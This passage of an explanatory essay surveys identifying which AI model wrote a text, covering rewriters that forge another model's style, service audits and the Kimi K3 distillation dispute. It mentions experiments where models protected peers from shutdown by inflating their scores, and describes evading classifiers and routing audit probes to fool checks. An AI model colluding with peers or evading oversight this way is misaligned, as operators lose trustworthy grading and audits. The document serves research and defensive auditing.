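In one example, a rewriter tried to make a GPT summary look like Gemini's. The classifier labelled the result Grok, so the rewrite avoided being identified as GPT but failed to pass as Gemini.

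Forging another model's style also evades correct attribution, so the forgery rate cannot exceed the evasion rate. With four candidate models, three labels are wrong, so a rewriter that does not aim at a particular model should hit any given target in about a third of its evasions. DIPPER, an ordinary paraphrasing model, evaded attribution 61.3% of the time and hit the chosen target a third as often, 20.4% of the time.

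### How well forgery works

Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1 mini summarise the same news articles, scientific papers, chat dialogues and how-to guides.

In this test, the forger and the investigator work from separate documents. The forger knows which model wrote each summary and which model to imitate, and has enough summaries by all four models to train a practice classifier. The forger can't see the investigator's classifiers or their training data, and can't test rewrites on those classifiers. The investigator has only the text, with no server logs or signed records, and uses three neural network classifiers and a simple one that weighs word counts. On unaltered summaries, these classifiers named the right model 85.9% of the time.

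The final rewriter is a small open model with 4 billion parameters. It receives only the summary and the names of the two models. Yuan and colleagues trained it with the help of a larger rewriter and compared both with six earlier methods on all 12 combinations of true author and target.

| Rewriter | Evasion | Forgery | Share of evasions that hit the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIPPER (no target) | 61.3% | 20.4% | 33% |
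| Best earlier method | 75.2% | 33.1% | 44% |
| Yuan and colleagues, larger rewriter | 80.8% | 50.7% | 63% |
| Yuan and colleagues, final rewriter | 85.7% | 60.8% | 71% |

The final rewriter beat the best earlier method by about 10 percentage points at evasion and 28 at forgery, so measuring only evasion would have missed most of the improvement. It also succeeded against four classifiers it had not practiced against, which suggests that different classifiers rely on many of the same stylistic habits. One of those four had the same design as the practice classifier, but leaving it out lowers the forgery rate on news only from 70.2% to 68.1%.

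| Documents | Accuracy on untouched summaries | Forgery rate |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| How-to guides | 84.5% | 67.4% |
| Chat dialogues | 75.9% | 58.5% |
| Scientific papers | 96.6% | 47.2% |

Forgery worked least well on scientific papers, mainly because only 5% of the rewrites aimed at Claude succeeded, compared with 70% on news. The other three targets averaged about 61% on scientific papers. Layout may be the reason. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, Claude's summary of a physics paper has headings, numbered points and bullets, but the rewriter turned it into a single plain paragraph. If layout is the main obstacle, a forger could probably overcome it, since headings are easier to copy than habits of wording.

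The forgery rate also depends on the investigator's list of candidates. Yuan and colleagues added the open model Gemma to the list and rescored the same news rewrites. The rate fell from 70.2% to 41.4%, because the classifiers now attributed many of the rewrites to Gemma. Adding Qwen, another open model, instead of Gemma lowered the rate to 48.0%. The rewriter was a Gemma model, but the classifiers also often attributed one family's rewrites to the other, so the rewrites apparently carried traces common to open models.

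More training, this time on summaries written by Gemma, overcame this defence. The small rewriter then passed off such summaries as the chosen commercial model's work 68.3% of the time, even with Gemma on the list.

A dishonest reseller could save money this way. Yuan and colleagues estimate that Gemma can write a thousand news summaries for about 38 cents, and that disguising them adds about one cent on a rented consumer graphics card. The same work would cost between $2.34 and $8.78 with premium commercial models at list prices. The estimate leaves out the cost of building the rewriter, and they offer no evidence that any provider does this. They will share the trained rewriters only with named researchers who request them for defensive work.

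Several features of the test favour the forger. A short summary gives a classifier little evidence, and with four candidates, a rewrite only has to resemble the target more than the other three. The classifiers were small, had no forged texts in their training data and had no "none of these" option. Nobody tried frontier models as judges, although the best of them recognise the big labs' undisguised writing almost perfectly. The four summarising models were also cheap versions from 2025, so imitating today's best models may be harder or easier than these figures suggest. But a forger who could test rewrites on the investigator's own classifier would probably do better than this one did.

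### What happens to the content

A forger usually needs the rewritten text to keep its content, because a poor summary may itself make a customer suspicious. In one example, GPT wrote that a lottery winner turned up for his usual 4am shift at a food factory the next day to hand in his notice. The rewrite meant to imitate Gemini breaks this into shorter sentences and keeps only the fact that he worked at the factory before deciding to quit.

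The final rewriter scored 0.659 out of 1 on an automatic measure of agreement with the original document, about the same as the 0.658 scored by an earlier method that gives a larger model five examples of the conversion. A stricter check gave a much worse result. Yuan and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, compare 720 rewrites by each method with the original news articles. It accepted a rewrite if the article supported it, allowing for minor faults. The share of rewrites that were both accepted and successful forgeries is the acceptance rate multiplied by the forgery rate among accepted rewrites.

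| Rewriter | Content accepted | Forgery rate among accepted rewrites | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with five examples | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| Yuan and colleagues, larger rewriter | 75% | 53% | 40% |
| Yuan and colleagues, final rewriter | 37% | 71% | 26% |

The final rewriter's forgeries don't depend on damaging the content, since its forgery rate was the same among accepted rewrites as among all of them (69%). But only about a quarter of its rewrites both kept the content and fooled the classifiers, barely more than with the five-example method. The larger rewriter is slower but more dangerous by this standard. The exact percentages are uncertain because the check covered only 60 articles and no person read the rewrites to check the judge's verdicts, but the difference between 75% and 37% is still too large to ignore.

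### Imitating a particular person

Forensic linguists have long dealt with people who imitate someone else's writing. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife, Debbie, on a trip around the world and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Linguists could still tell his writing from hers because Debbie used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

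Zeng and Nini tested whether GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could do better. They gave it samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. The four kinds of prompt ranged from a one-sentence instruction to a procedure in which the model drafts several plans and versions and votes for the best. They then checked whether six verification methods would attribute the result to that person.

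As with the odds in the Federalist study, a positive score favours the supposed author and a negative one favours somebody else. The great majority of scores were negative. One neural method, AdHominem, gave mostly inconclusive scores, and every method's scores were least conclusive for emails. The elaborate prompts were no more successful overall than the one-sentence instruction.

The imitations had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the real people's writing. People reuse their favourite phrases, and some verification methods check for this repetition, so text with too little of it stands out.

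But a method can reject imitations without being good at recognising the person being imitated. On emails, the neural method LUAR rejected imitations 69% more often than it rejected real emails by other people. It can't have rejected more than 100% of the imitations, so it rejected at most 59% of the real emails and wrongly accepted at least 41%. Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR and a similar method were partly detecting AI text. Detecting AI text would help to expose a model posing as a person, but not one model posing as another, because both write AI text.

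Newer models are not much better at imitating people from a simple prompt. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six of them on 100 Amazon reviewers whose styles were unusually consistent. Each model read three reviews by one person and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. Gupta and Ishihara counted an imitation as successful if its LUAR distance from the samples was below 0.265, the value that best separated pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

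Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Reviews by two different people were 0.37 apart on average. For every model except Gemini, the average distance between an imitation and the samples it imitated was between 0.38 and 0.49, so a review by someone else would typically have been a closer match.

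Gemini succeeded largely by copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its 200 reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples. With the other, which included a firm instruction not to copy, there were still 690. The reviewers repeated only 58 sentences between one half of their reviews and the other. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini changed only "fitbit" to "the developers". An investigator who has the same samples can detect this kind of imitation with a simple search for shared sentences.

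Much of the difference between these failures and the 60.8% forgery rate probably comes from the effort involved. Prompting also worked poorly for forging a model's style, with the best earlier method reaching only 33.1%. Yuan and colleagues did much better by training a rewriter with the help of a practice classifier. Training can also help imitate people, although neither of these two studies tried it, and more strategic attacks have already worked. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study in which Alperin and colleagues used open models to fool a verification method up to 78% of the time. The tasks also differ, since a verification method can reject a text outright, whereas the classifiers in the forging study had to name a model.

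The negative results therefore apply mainly to amateurs who give a chatbot a few writing samples. Neither study tested whether a relative or colleague would believe the messages, so even an amateur may be able to deceive them.

### Evidence beyond the wording

A paraphrase mostly keeps a text's claims and the connections between them, so some researchers look for a model's habits in how it builds an argument or organises a document.

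Kikteva, Romazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Show Me How You Reason and I'll Tell You Who You Are*, identify which model wrote a text from its argument graph. A program picks out the statements in the text and works out how they relate as claims, reasons and objections. Suppose an essay proposes closing a street to cars, gives two reasons, raises an objection to one of them and answers it. Its graph has five points, with lines showing which statements support or oppose which others. A neural network designed for graphs learns to tell models apart by these patterns. Paraphrasing a text rewords its statements but should leave the lines between them unchanged.

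Kikteva and colleagues compared this method with Longformer, a standard neural network for long texts. Their method was up to 27 percentage points more accurate on text that had been paraphrased or back-translated (translated into another language and back). It was also 19 points more accurate on model versions absent from the training data, which may matter more in practice.

The 27-point gain is the largest in the tests, but it does not show how accurate the new method is. If paraphrasing had reduced Longformer's accuracy to 30%, for example, the new method would reach 57% and still be wrong for 43% of the texts.

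In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) compared the structure of whole documents written by humans and AI. He collected 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT and had five models write their own versions from a short description of each. Another model answered 176 multiple-choice questions about every post, such as how it ends and what kind of evidence it uses. Typical AI posts stated their thesis and outline before the first section, contrasted a modern approach with an old one, and ended by restating the thesis.

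A classifier using only these answers separated human posts from AI posts with a macro-F1 of 97.0 out of 100. Madler then had each model reword its own posts while keeping every claim, fact and link. The rewording replaced 73% of the 13-word sequences, but the score fell only to 96.1.

This is weaker evidence for structure than it seems, because the rewording hardly affected the evidence from style either. A second classifier used 27 questions about writing style, and its score fell by about the same amount, from 88.1 to 87.1. Each model reworded its own text, so it may have replaced some of its habitual phrases with other habitual phrases of its own. A harsher attack might still show that structure survives better than style.

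Structure also helps identify which model wrote a post. With people and the five models as candidates, the classifier named the right source for 68.6% of posts, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It did best on human posts and worst on Claude's, which it often confused with those of other models. Madler reports these results only for the posts as first written; for the reworded ones, he reports only the human-or-AI result. He runs a company that sells a product for making web pages more visible in AI search answers, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He has published the questions, prompts and code so that others can check the work.

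Neither study tested forgery, since the paraphrasing, back-translation and rewording were not meant to make a text resemble another model's work. A forger could train a rewriter against a classifier based on a text's structure, as Yuan and colleagues did against one that uses the text itself.

Some structural habits would be harder to forge than wording, because changing which claims support which can change what a text means. Others would be easy to hide, since anyone can delete an announcement of the outline or a closing summary without losing content. These features were among the most useful in Madler's test. Structure also helps little with texts as short as the forged summaries, which have room for only a few claims.

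### Who gets the blame

A successful evasion hides who is responsible for a text. It can also lead to a false accusation if the classifier has to choose from a list, as when it labeled the GPT summary Grok. Which model is wrongly named is largely a matter of chance, and a cautious investigator can avoid the error by using a method that allows the answer "none of these".

A forger chooses whom to blame and tries to make the evidence against them look strong. Someone could make a rival's model appear to have written a fraudulent message, or make a developer appear to have trained its model on another company's output. The accused company would then have to explain a stylistic match it did not create.

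The averages from the forging study show how much possible forgery weakens the evidence. Suppose a classifier labels a summary Gemini. On untouched text, it gives this label to about 86% of Gemini's summaries and, if its errors fall evenly on the wrong candidates, to about 4.7% of the other models' summaries. The label therefore multiplies the odds that Gemini wrote the summary by about 18. If somebody has rewritten all the other models' summaries to look like Gemini's, 60.8% of those also get the label, which then multiplies the odds by only 1.4. If somebody has rewritten a tenth of them, the label multiplies the odds by about 8.

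An investigator therefore has to judge, from evidence other than style, how likely it is that someone had both the motive and the means to forge the text. A provider whose model did write a harmful text can also claim that someone forged the model's style, and a classifier's label alone can't disprove this.

Forged text can mislead a classifier even when there is a lot of it. Taking the majority verdict over many answers helps when the classifier's errors are random, but forgeries push the errors towards the same wrong model. If each forged answer has a 61% chance of being labelled Gemini, independently of the others, the majority verdict on 101 answers will be Gemini about 99% of the time.

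The proportion of summaries labelled Gemini is more informative than the majority label. The classifier should label about 87 of 101 genuine Gemini summaries as Gemini, but only about 61 of 101 forgeries. An investigator who knows the classifier's normal accuracy on that kind of text could notice the shortfall, although a better forger would make it smaller.

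## Checking which model is behind a service or an agent

In September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, of passing off Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot "silently forwarded customer requests to Claude", relaying almost 300,000 in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The vast majority went to Opus, one of Anthropic's more expensive models. Anthropic accuses another Chinese company, DeepSeek, of doing much the same.

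Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has rejected as groundless the US government's accusations that Chinese companies train their models on American ones, but that doesn't address which model answered Kimi's customers. The accusation against Moonshot is detailed but unconfirmed. Anthropic, which competes with both companies, has published totals and examples for the Moonshot case, but not the underlying records.

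Customers usually worry about the opposite swap, in which a provider charges for an expensive model and runs a cheap one. If Anthropic is right, some Kimi users got an expensive model without asking for it, and anyone who judged Kimi by the answers they received was partly judging Claude. The users' data would also have gone to a company they had not chosen. One engineer at a large state-owned enterprise had entered internal code and working credentials from several Chinese companies.

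A customer in this position needs to check whether the service is using the model it promised. There are three main ways to investigate this using only the service's answers.

### A style classifier on ordinary answers

The first method is to train a classifier like those of Sun and colleagues. The customer collects answers known to come from the promised model and answers from likely substitutes, trains the classifier on both, and runs it on the service's answers. If the developer has published the model's weights, the customer can run the model privately to get genuine samples.

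This works best when the service replaces every answer. If it forwards only 1% of requests to another model, a customer who sends 300 requests should get about three forwarded answers. But a classifier with a 1% false positive rate will also flag about three of the genuine answers, so the customer sees about six flags instead of three. An honest service would produce six or more flags about 8% of the time, so six flags are only weak evidence of forwarding. Nobody outside Moonshot knows what share of Kimi's traffic the 300,000 requests made up.

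Anthropic says that Moonshot also trained its models on Claude's output, which could make Kimi's own answers resemble Claude's.

The classifier also fails when the substitute is nearly the same model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several auditing methods on substitutions that a provider might plausibly make. One was quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the model needs, so the provider can serve it more cheaply. The rounding shifts the model's probabilities only slightly, perhaps from 0.600 to 0.597 for a given word, so its habits of wording barely change. Classifiers trained to tell a model from its quantised version did little better than guessing.

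### Probe questions

The second method replaces ordinary prompts with ones chosen because different models answer them differently. One version, *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025), sends a short series of these prompts and gives all the answers to a trained network, which identifies the model. Some are questions about the model itself, some are requests it should refuse, and others are malformed or nonsensical. Refusals are useful because each developer trains its models to refuse in its own way.

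LLMmap distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight probe queries, even when the system prompt and sampling settings were unknown. Distinguishing closely related models with the same confidence from ordinary answers would take far more queries.

Asking "Which model are you?" is much less reliable. A provider can instruct Claude in the system prompt to call itself Kimi, and a model may name the wrong developer because its training data contains other models' answers. LLMmap can still use this question because it analyzes how the model answers as well as the name it gives.

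Probes are recognisable, so a provider that knows them can send those requests to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute. Cai and colleagues describe the same trick for benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that some auditors use to check whether a service performs as well as it should.

A service can easily send only some requests to a different model. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that revealed the use of certain coding tools, such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and relayed selected users' requests to Opus. If so, an auditor who tested DeepSeek through its chat website would have found nothing wrong. Tests need to resemble the traffic they are meant to check and arrive through the same tools.

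### Comparing two samples

The third method, from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025), tests whether a service's answers follow the same probabilities as the promised model's, without trying to name the model behind the service. It uses the logic of a two-sample test, which statisticians use to decide whether two groups of measurements differ by more than chance.

1. Choose some prompts and run the genuine model on each one several times. These answers are the reference sample.
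2. Send the same prompts to the service the same number of times, with the same sampling settings.
3. Assume, as the null hypothesis, that both samples come from the same model and settings.
4. Measure how similar answers are within each sample and between the two. If the null hypothesis is true, an answer from the service should resemble a reference answer about as much as it resembles another answer from the service.
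5. Work out how large a difference chance alone would produce. One way is to shuffle the labels "reference" and "service" at random within each prompt and measure again, many times.
6. Reject the null hypothesis if very few of the shuffles, say under 1%, produce a difference as large as the real one.

For step 4, the test uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If R is a reference answer, S is an answer from the service, and k is a score for the similarity of two answers, then

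MMD² = average k(R, R′) + average k(S, S′) − 2 · average k(R, S)

where R′ and S′ are further answers from the same samples. Gao and colleagues' best test used a simple score that counts the positions at which two answers have the same character.

Suppose the genuine model and the service are each asked ten times to name a fruit. The model outputs "apple" seven times and "banana" three times, while the service outputs "apple" three times and "banana" seven times. Let k be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is 0.58 within each sample (counting each answer's match with itself) and 0.42 between them, so MMD² = 0.58 + 0.58 − 0.84 = 0.32. About 18% of random shuffles of the answers produce a difference at least this large, so one prompt is weak evidence that the models differ. If ten prompts each showed the same difference, only about one shuffle in a thousand would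 produce a total at least as large. The test is powerful because it adds up many small differences, as the Federalist study did.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that had been compressed, watermarked or given further training. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it detected the typical change 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Answers from 11 of the services did not match those from the weights Meta published.

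A rejection shows that customers were not getting the reference model in its reference configuration, but those 11 providers were not necessarily cheating. The test detects any difference in the output, and a hidden system prompt or a different way of cutting off long answers could cause one. The test also can't be used to identify which model produced the answers.

The method needs a trustworthy reference, which is harder to get when a model's weights are secret. A customer who buys Claude access from a reseller can compare the answers with those from Anthropic's own service. But if a developer changes its own model without announcing it, outsiders can detect the change only if they saved earlier samples.

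Mixing models is a more serious problem. Cai and colleagues found that tests on text alone have difficulty detecting a substitute model when the provider uses it for only some requests, chosen at random. This is because, if a share q of the answers comes from the substitute, the expected MMD² is only q² times what it would be with full substitution. When a provider swaps one answer in ten, the signal falls to a hundredth of its full strength, while the noise stays about the same.

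Log probabilities, which record how likely a model was to choose each token, give stronger evidence. An auditor can read them directly instead of estimating probabilities from hundreds of answers, and even compressing the model may shift them detectably. But many services don't provide them, and the same weights produce slightly different values on different chips and software. An audit has to tolerate these differences, so a dishonest provider could hide a small change to the model among them.

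### A test with a guaranteed error rate

All three methods need many answers, but an organisation may have only a single document to check. Many institutions run their own language model and want to be sure that staff do not use outside ones. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2025) designed statistical tests of whether the approved model wrote a document, and proved a limit on the tests' error rate.

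They set up two pairs of hypotheses. In the first, the text came either from one known set of models (such as the organisation's own) or from another (such as models it has banned). In the second, it came either from a known model or from any unknown one. The second pair is the open-set problem that many of the trained classifiers failed to solve.

An earlier version of the work, *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2025), explains the statistic. It compares how surprising the text is to the approved model with how surprising the model expects its own text to be:

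surprise = −(1/n) · Σ log p(each token, given the tokens before it)

expected surprise = the average entropy of the model's probabilities at those n points

If the approved model wrote the text, the two numbers get closer as the text gets longer. Suppose that at every step the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, so its entropy is 0.47 bits. In its own text, the rarer token appears about 10% of the time, so the average surprise is also about 0.47 bits. If another writer chooses the rarer token 40% of the time, the average surprise is 1.42 bits, well above the expected 0.47.

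Radvand and colleagues prove that the rates of both kinds of error, rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one, shrink exponentially as the text grows. For example, if the upper limit on an error rate were 10% at 100 tokens and fell at a constant exponential rate, it would be 1% at 200 tokens and 0.1% at 300. This limit follows from the model's own probabilities, whereas most detectors' error rates come from trials on particular texts. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method detected all the relevant texts in collections of news and stories and 96% in a collection based on Wikipedia.

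The test requires those probabilities but no training. Radvand and colleagues also show how to estimate the probabilities by sampling when only the model's output is available, and how many samples are needed for essentially the same guarantee.

The test's mathematical guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, and someone with a finished document may not know the prompt or temperature used to generate it. If an employee asked the approved model for an unusual style, the text could look surprising to a tester who doesn't have the prompt. The guarantee also covers only text as the model generated it, so Radvand and colleagues ran experiments to see how well the test works on deliberately edited text. The test is much better suited to an organisation that keeps its prompts and settings than to an outsider with a single page of text.

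### Models that recognise their peers

The same question arises when several models work together as agents. If one agent grades another's work, the operator may want to hide the name of the model that wrote it, as journals do with authors in blind review. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) tested whether hiding the name is enough to conceal the model's identity.

The concern comes from experiments by Potter and colleagues, in which models sometimes protected other models from being shut down, for instance by inflating their scores. Dietrich works on TRUST, a system in which three agents assess a political statement from critical, balanced and charitable viewpoints, and a supervisor grades the statement's credibility from A to E. Removing the models' names from the prompts had reduced identity-linked bias but not eliminated it. Dietrich had earlier conjectured that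 style would be only a weak clue to which model wrote a short text in a fixed role.

To test this, Dietrich had four commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large) each analyse 55 political statements five times with the same system prompt. Texts by two open models, Qwen and Llama, formed a fifth class called "unknown". He then gave Claude and Llama the commercial models' texts and asked them to name the source of each, first with no examples and then with 40 labelled ones. For comparison, he trained T5, a small network of 220 million parameters, on all five classes.

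| Who identified the texts | Possible answers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 4 | about 0.20 |
| Llama, 40 examples | 4 | 0.387 |
| Claude, no examples | 4 | 0.705 |
| Claude, 40 examples | 4 | 0.996 |
| T5, political statements absent from training | 5 | 0.991 |
| T5, 24 newly written statements | 5 | 0.978 |

Guessing among four models would score about 0.25, so Llama without examples did no better than chance, though Dietrich tested it on only about 200 texts. He reports 47.3% for Llama with examples. The conjecture was clearly wrong, because both Claude and T5 recognised the style easily. T5 reached 0.977 with only about 440 training texts.

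Some of the clues were obvious, and an operator could remove them with a simple filter. GPT-5.2 repeatedly used the phrase "not verifiable as stated", and Gemini sometimes mentioned that Google had trained it. Much like the probe questions above, five of the statements were meant to provoke a characteristic reaction, in this case by insulting the AI system. Claude recognised 92% of its own responses to these five.

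T5's score of 0.951 for the "unknown" class on the new statements doesn't show that it would recognise a model it had never seen, because it was trained on labelled examples of that class, apparently by the same two models as in the test. Claude identified 97% of Gemini's texts, 79% of its own, 62% of GPT's and 44% of Mistral's. Dietrich suggests that Claude may be better at recognising its own writing, but that is not the most natural explanation, given its higher score on Gemini's texts.

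The study shows that removing names is not enough to make review among agents anonymous. Claude named the sources when Dietrich asked it to and gave it a list of four candidates. The study doesn't show whether an agent grading an argument would make the same guess unasked and change the grade because of it, or how often this would matter in practice.

Dietrich recommends paraphrasing each agent's output before another agent sees it, but warns that this may change the meaning. Paraphrasing may also not be enough, since much of a model's style survived it in tests by Modarres and colleagues. An operator who relies on paraphrasing should therefore run a classifier on the rewritten text to check that it worked.

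The result is more encouraging for an operator who needs to trace a harmful output to its source. The operator knows which models are in the system, so the classifier only has to choose among those, and the operator can generate as many training examples as necessary. But the classifier identifies only the model. If three agents in different roles all run on Claude, identifying Claude doesn't show which of them wrote the text. Dietrich's texts all came from one prompt, so they can't show whether style also distinguishes the roles.

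### Logs and signed records

An operator can keep track of which agent wrote each message by recording the agent's identity when the message is written. A server log lists each request, when it arrived and which model answered it. The operator can use these records to check whether a compressed version of the model was running or which of three Claude agents wrote a sentence, neither of which can be determined from style. This works even for a single short answer, and imitating another model's style doesn't change the log entry.

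Anthropic's case against Moonshot rests on evidence of this kind. Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts in reseller networks, then works out which organisation is behind them. It could do this because the forwarded requests reached its own servers. Kimi's customers could not see that traffic. In principle, a customer could include a unique, meaningless phrase in a request to Kimi and later ask Anthropic whether it had received that phrase. A match would be far stronger evidence than any resemblance in style.

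Logs can also show activity that doesn't affect the answers users receive. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations to Claude to produce training data but did not show those users Claude's replies. Every answer they received came from Xiaomi's own model, so the tests described above would not have detected that their data had gone to another company.

The company under suspicion usually keeps the logs, and can withhold or alter them. An outside authority may be able to demand them. China's internet regulator is investigating Moonshot and DeepSeek over the alleged transfer of user data, according to people quoted in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Moonshot's records of outgoing requests could confirm or refute what Anthropic says it received.

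Digital signatures make it harder to alter records unnoticed. The server combines the request, the answer, the time and the model's name, and signs them with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record hasn't changed since. In a system of agents, each agent could have its own key. The operator could keep the signatures but hide them from the agents doing the grading, so that graders wouldn't see the author's name but the operator could still trace the author later.

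A signature proves who made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. If Moonshot signed a record saying that Kimi had written an answer, the signature would be valid even if Claude had written it. Signatures from the model's developer are more useful. If Anthropic signed Claude's answers, a reseller could not pass off a cheaper model's answer as a signed one from Claude. But a company that wanted to hide its use of Claude could delete the signature.

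Cai and colleagues discuss a stronger option, the trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a chip that measures the program and weights loaded into it and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. A customer can compare that measurement with the one published for the promised model, and even compressing the model would change the measurement. The customer has to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider. The protection can slow the service down, and the provider has to agree to install it.

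Style evidence doesn't require the provider's agreement, so it remains useful despite its errors. A customer can run a sample test without telling the provider, and a classifier can examine answers saved months earlier, even if nobody was keeping signed records then. A suspicious result is a reason to ask for the logs. If the provider refuses, the customer has only a statistical finding, which may justify changing supplier but would rarely prove fraud on its own.

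## Kimi K3 and style as evidence of copying

When a service forwards a question to another company's model, that company's servers log the request. Distillation is harder to see from outside because the public sees only the finished model. If that model writes like the one it learned from, its style is one of the few traces outsiders can examine. In 2026, stylistic evidence became part of a dispute between the US government and Moonshot AI over the model Kimi K3.

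### The accusation and the dates

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The release post said that K3's overall performance still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beat every other model tested. Two days later, the Vietnamese news site GenK reported in *Kimi K3 của Trung Quốc bất ngờ tự nhận là Claude* (2026) that K3 had called itself Claude and that people suspected Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model.

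On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply the next day that the dates would mean Moonshot had trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS". Xian put Fable's public release at July 1 and K3's launch at July 15. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the post and reports that other AI experts called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. That last argument is about whether distillation is theft,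 and it would apply even if Moonshot had done everything Kratsios alleged.

Xian's count leaves out Fable's first release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw it, and it returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Fable was therefore available for about three days in June and another 15 in July before K3's release, which came 37 days after Fable's first launch.

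Xian is right that nobody trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from nothing in that time. But a developer can add another model's answers at the end, when it tunes a nearly finished model on a much smaller set of examples. According to Kimi's post, an early version of K3 did most of the team's optimisation of kernels (low-level code for graphics chips) late in development, so a capable K3 existed before the release. Collecting the answers need not take long either. Anthropic says that Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, exchanged over 3 million messages with Claude in ten days. The dates make it very unlikely that K3 got most of its ability from Fable, but it could have had some late training on Fable's answers. It could also have learned from older Claude models, which had been available for much longer.

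In September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It states that Moonshot took "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, though its section on Moonshot gives no volume or dates. Anthropic's report from the same month describes campaigns against its Opus models and says that only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models. That case is probably Zhipu's, because the report describes Zhipu trying Fable and giving up, and its account of Moonshot doesn't mention Fable. The agencies and Anthropic agree that Moonshot distilled Claude, but only the agencies say that it used Fable.

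K3's use of the name Claude is weak evidence for either version, since a model's account of itself is unreliable and its developer can easily change it. If Anthropic is right about the forwarded requests, a few of the users may have been talking to Claude itself. By July 28, K3 no longer introduced itself as Claude, according to the Argentine site RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026). By then, two researchers had tested whether the reports were true and when various models accept another model's identity. Writing habits are better evidence because they are harder to remove than a name.

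### What the detectors made of K3

Desai and colleagues used texts from K3 and 33 other models for the lab-naming test in *Frontier models need only one text*. The three best detectors (Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) each attributed at least 89% of K3's 75 texts to Claude, and none attributed any to Moonshot. Each also attributed at least 89% of the texts from GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August, to Claude.

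Fable 5.2 usually recognized the style of earlier Kimi models. It attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) and 77% of those by K2.6 (April) to Moonshot. Other labs' newer models also stopped writing in a style recognizable as their own lab's.

| Lab | Older model | Fable 5.2 named the right lab | Newer model | Fable 5.2 named the right lab | Lab that the detectors mostly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
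| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 77% | Kimi K3 | 0% | Anthropic |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.1 | 11% | GLM-5.3 | 0% | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6 27B | 89% | Qwen3.8 Max | 0% | OpenAI |
| MiniMax | M2.5 | 7% | M3 | 0% | OpenAI |
| xAI | – | – | Grok 4.7 | 5% | OpenAI |

(The last column is about the newer models.)

Desai and colleagues consider these errors consistent with reports of distillation. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. The US agencies say that Alibaba distilled GPT-5 as well as Claude.

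A simpler explanation is that K3 was unfamiliar to Fable 5.2, whose training data ends in June 2026. K3 came out in July. The test included seven models released after June by labs other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Fable 5.2 recognised none of them more than 15% of the time, whether or not anyone had accused the lab of copying Claude. Given text from an unfamiliar model, a detector may just name a famous lab. The drop from 77% to 0% would be expected if K3 had copied Claude, but also if K3 had simply changed and Fable 5.2 had nothing to compare it with.

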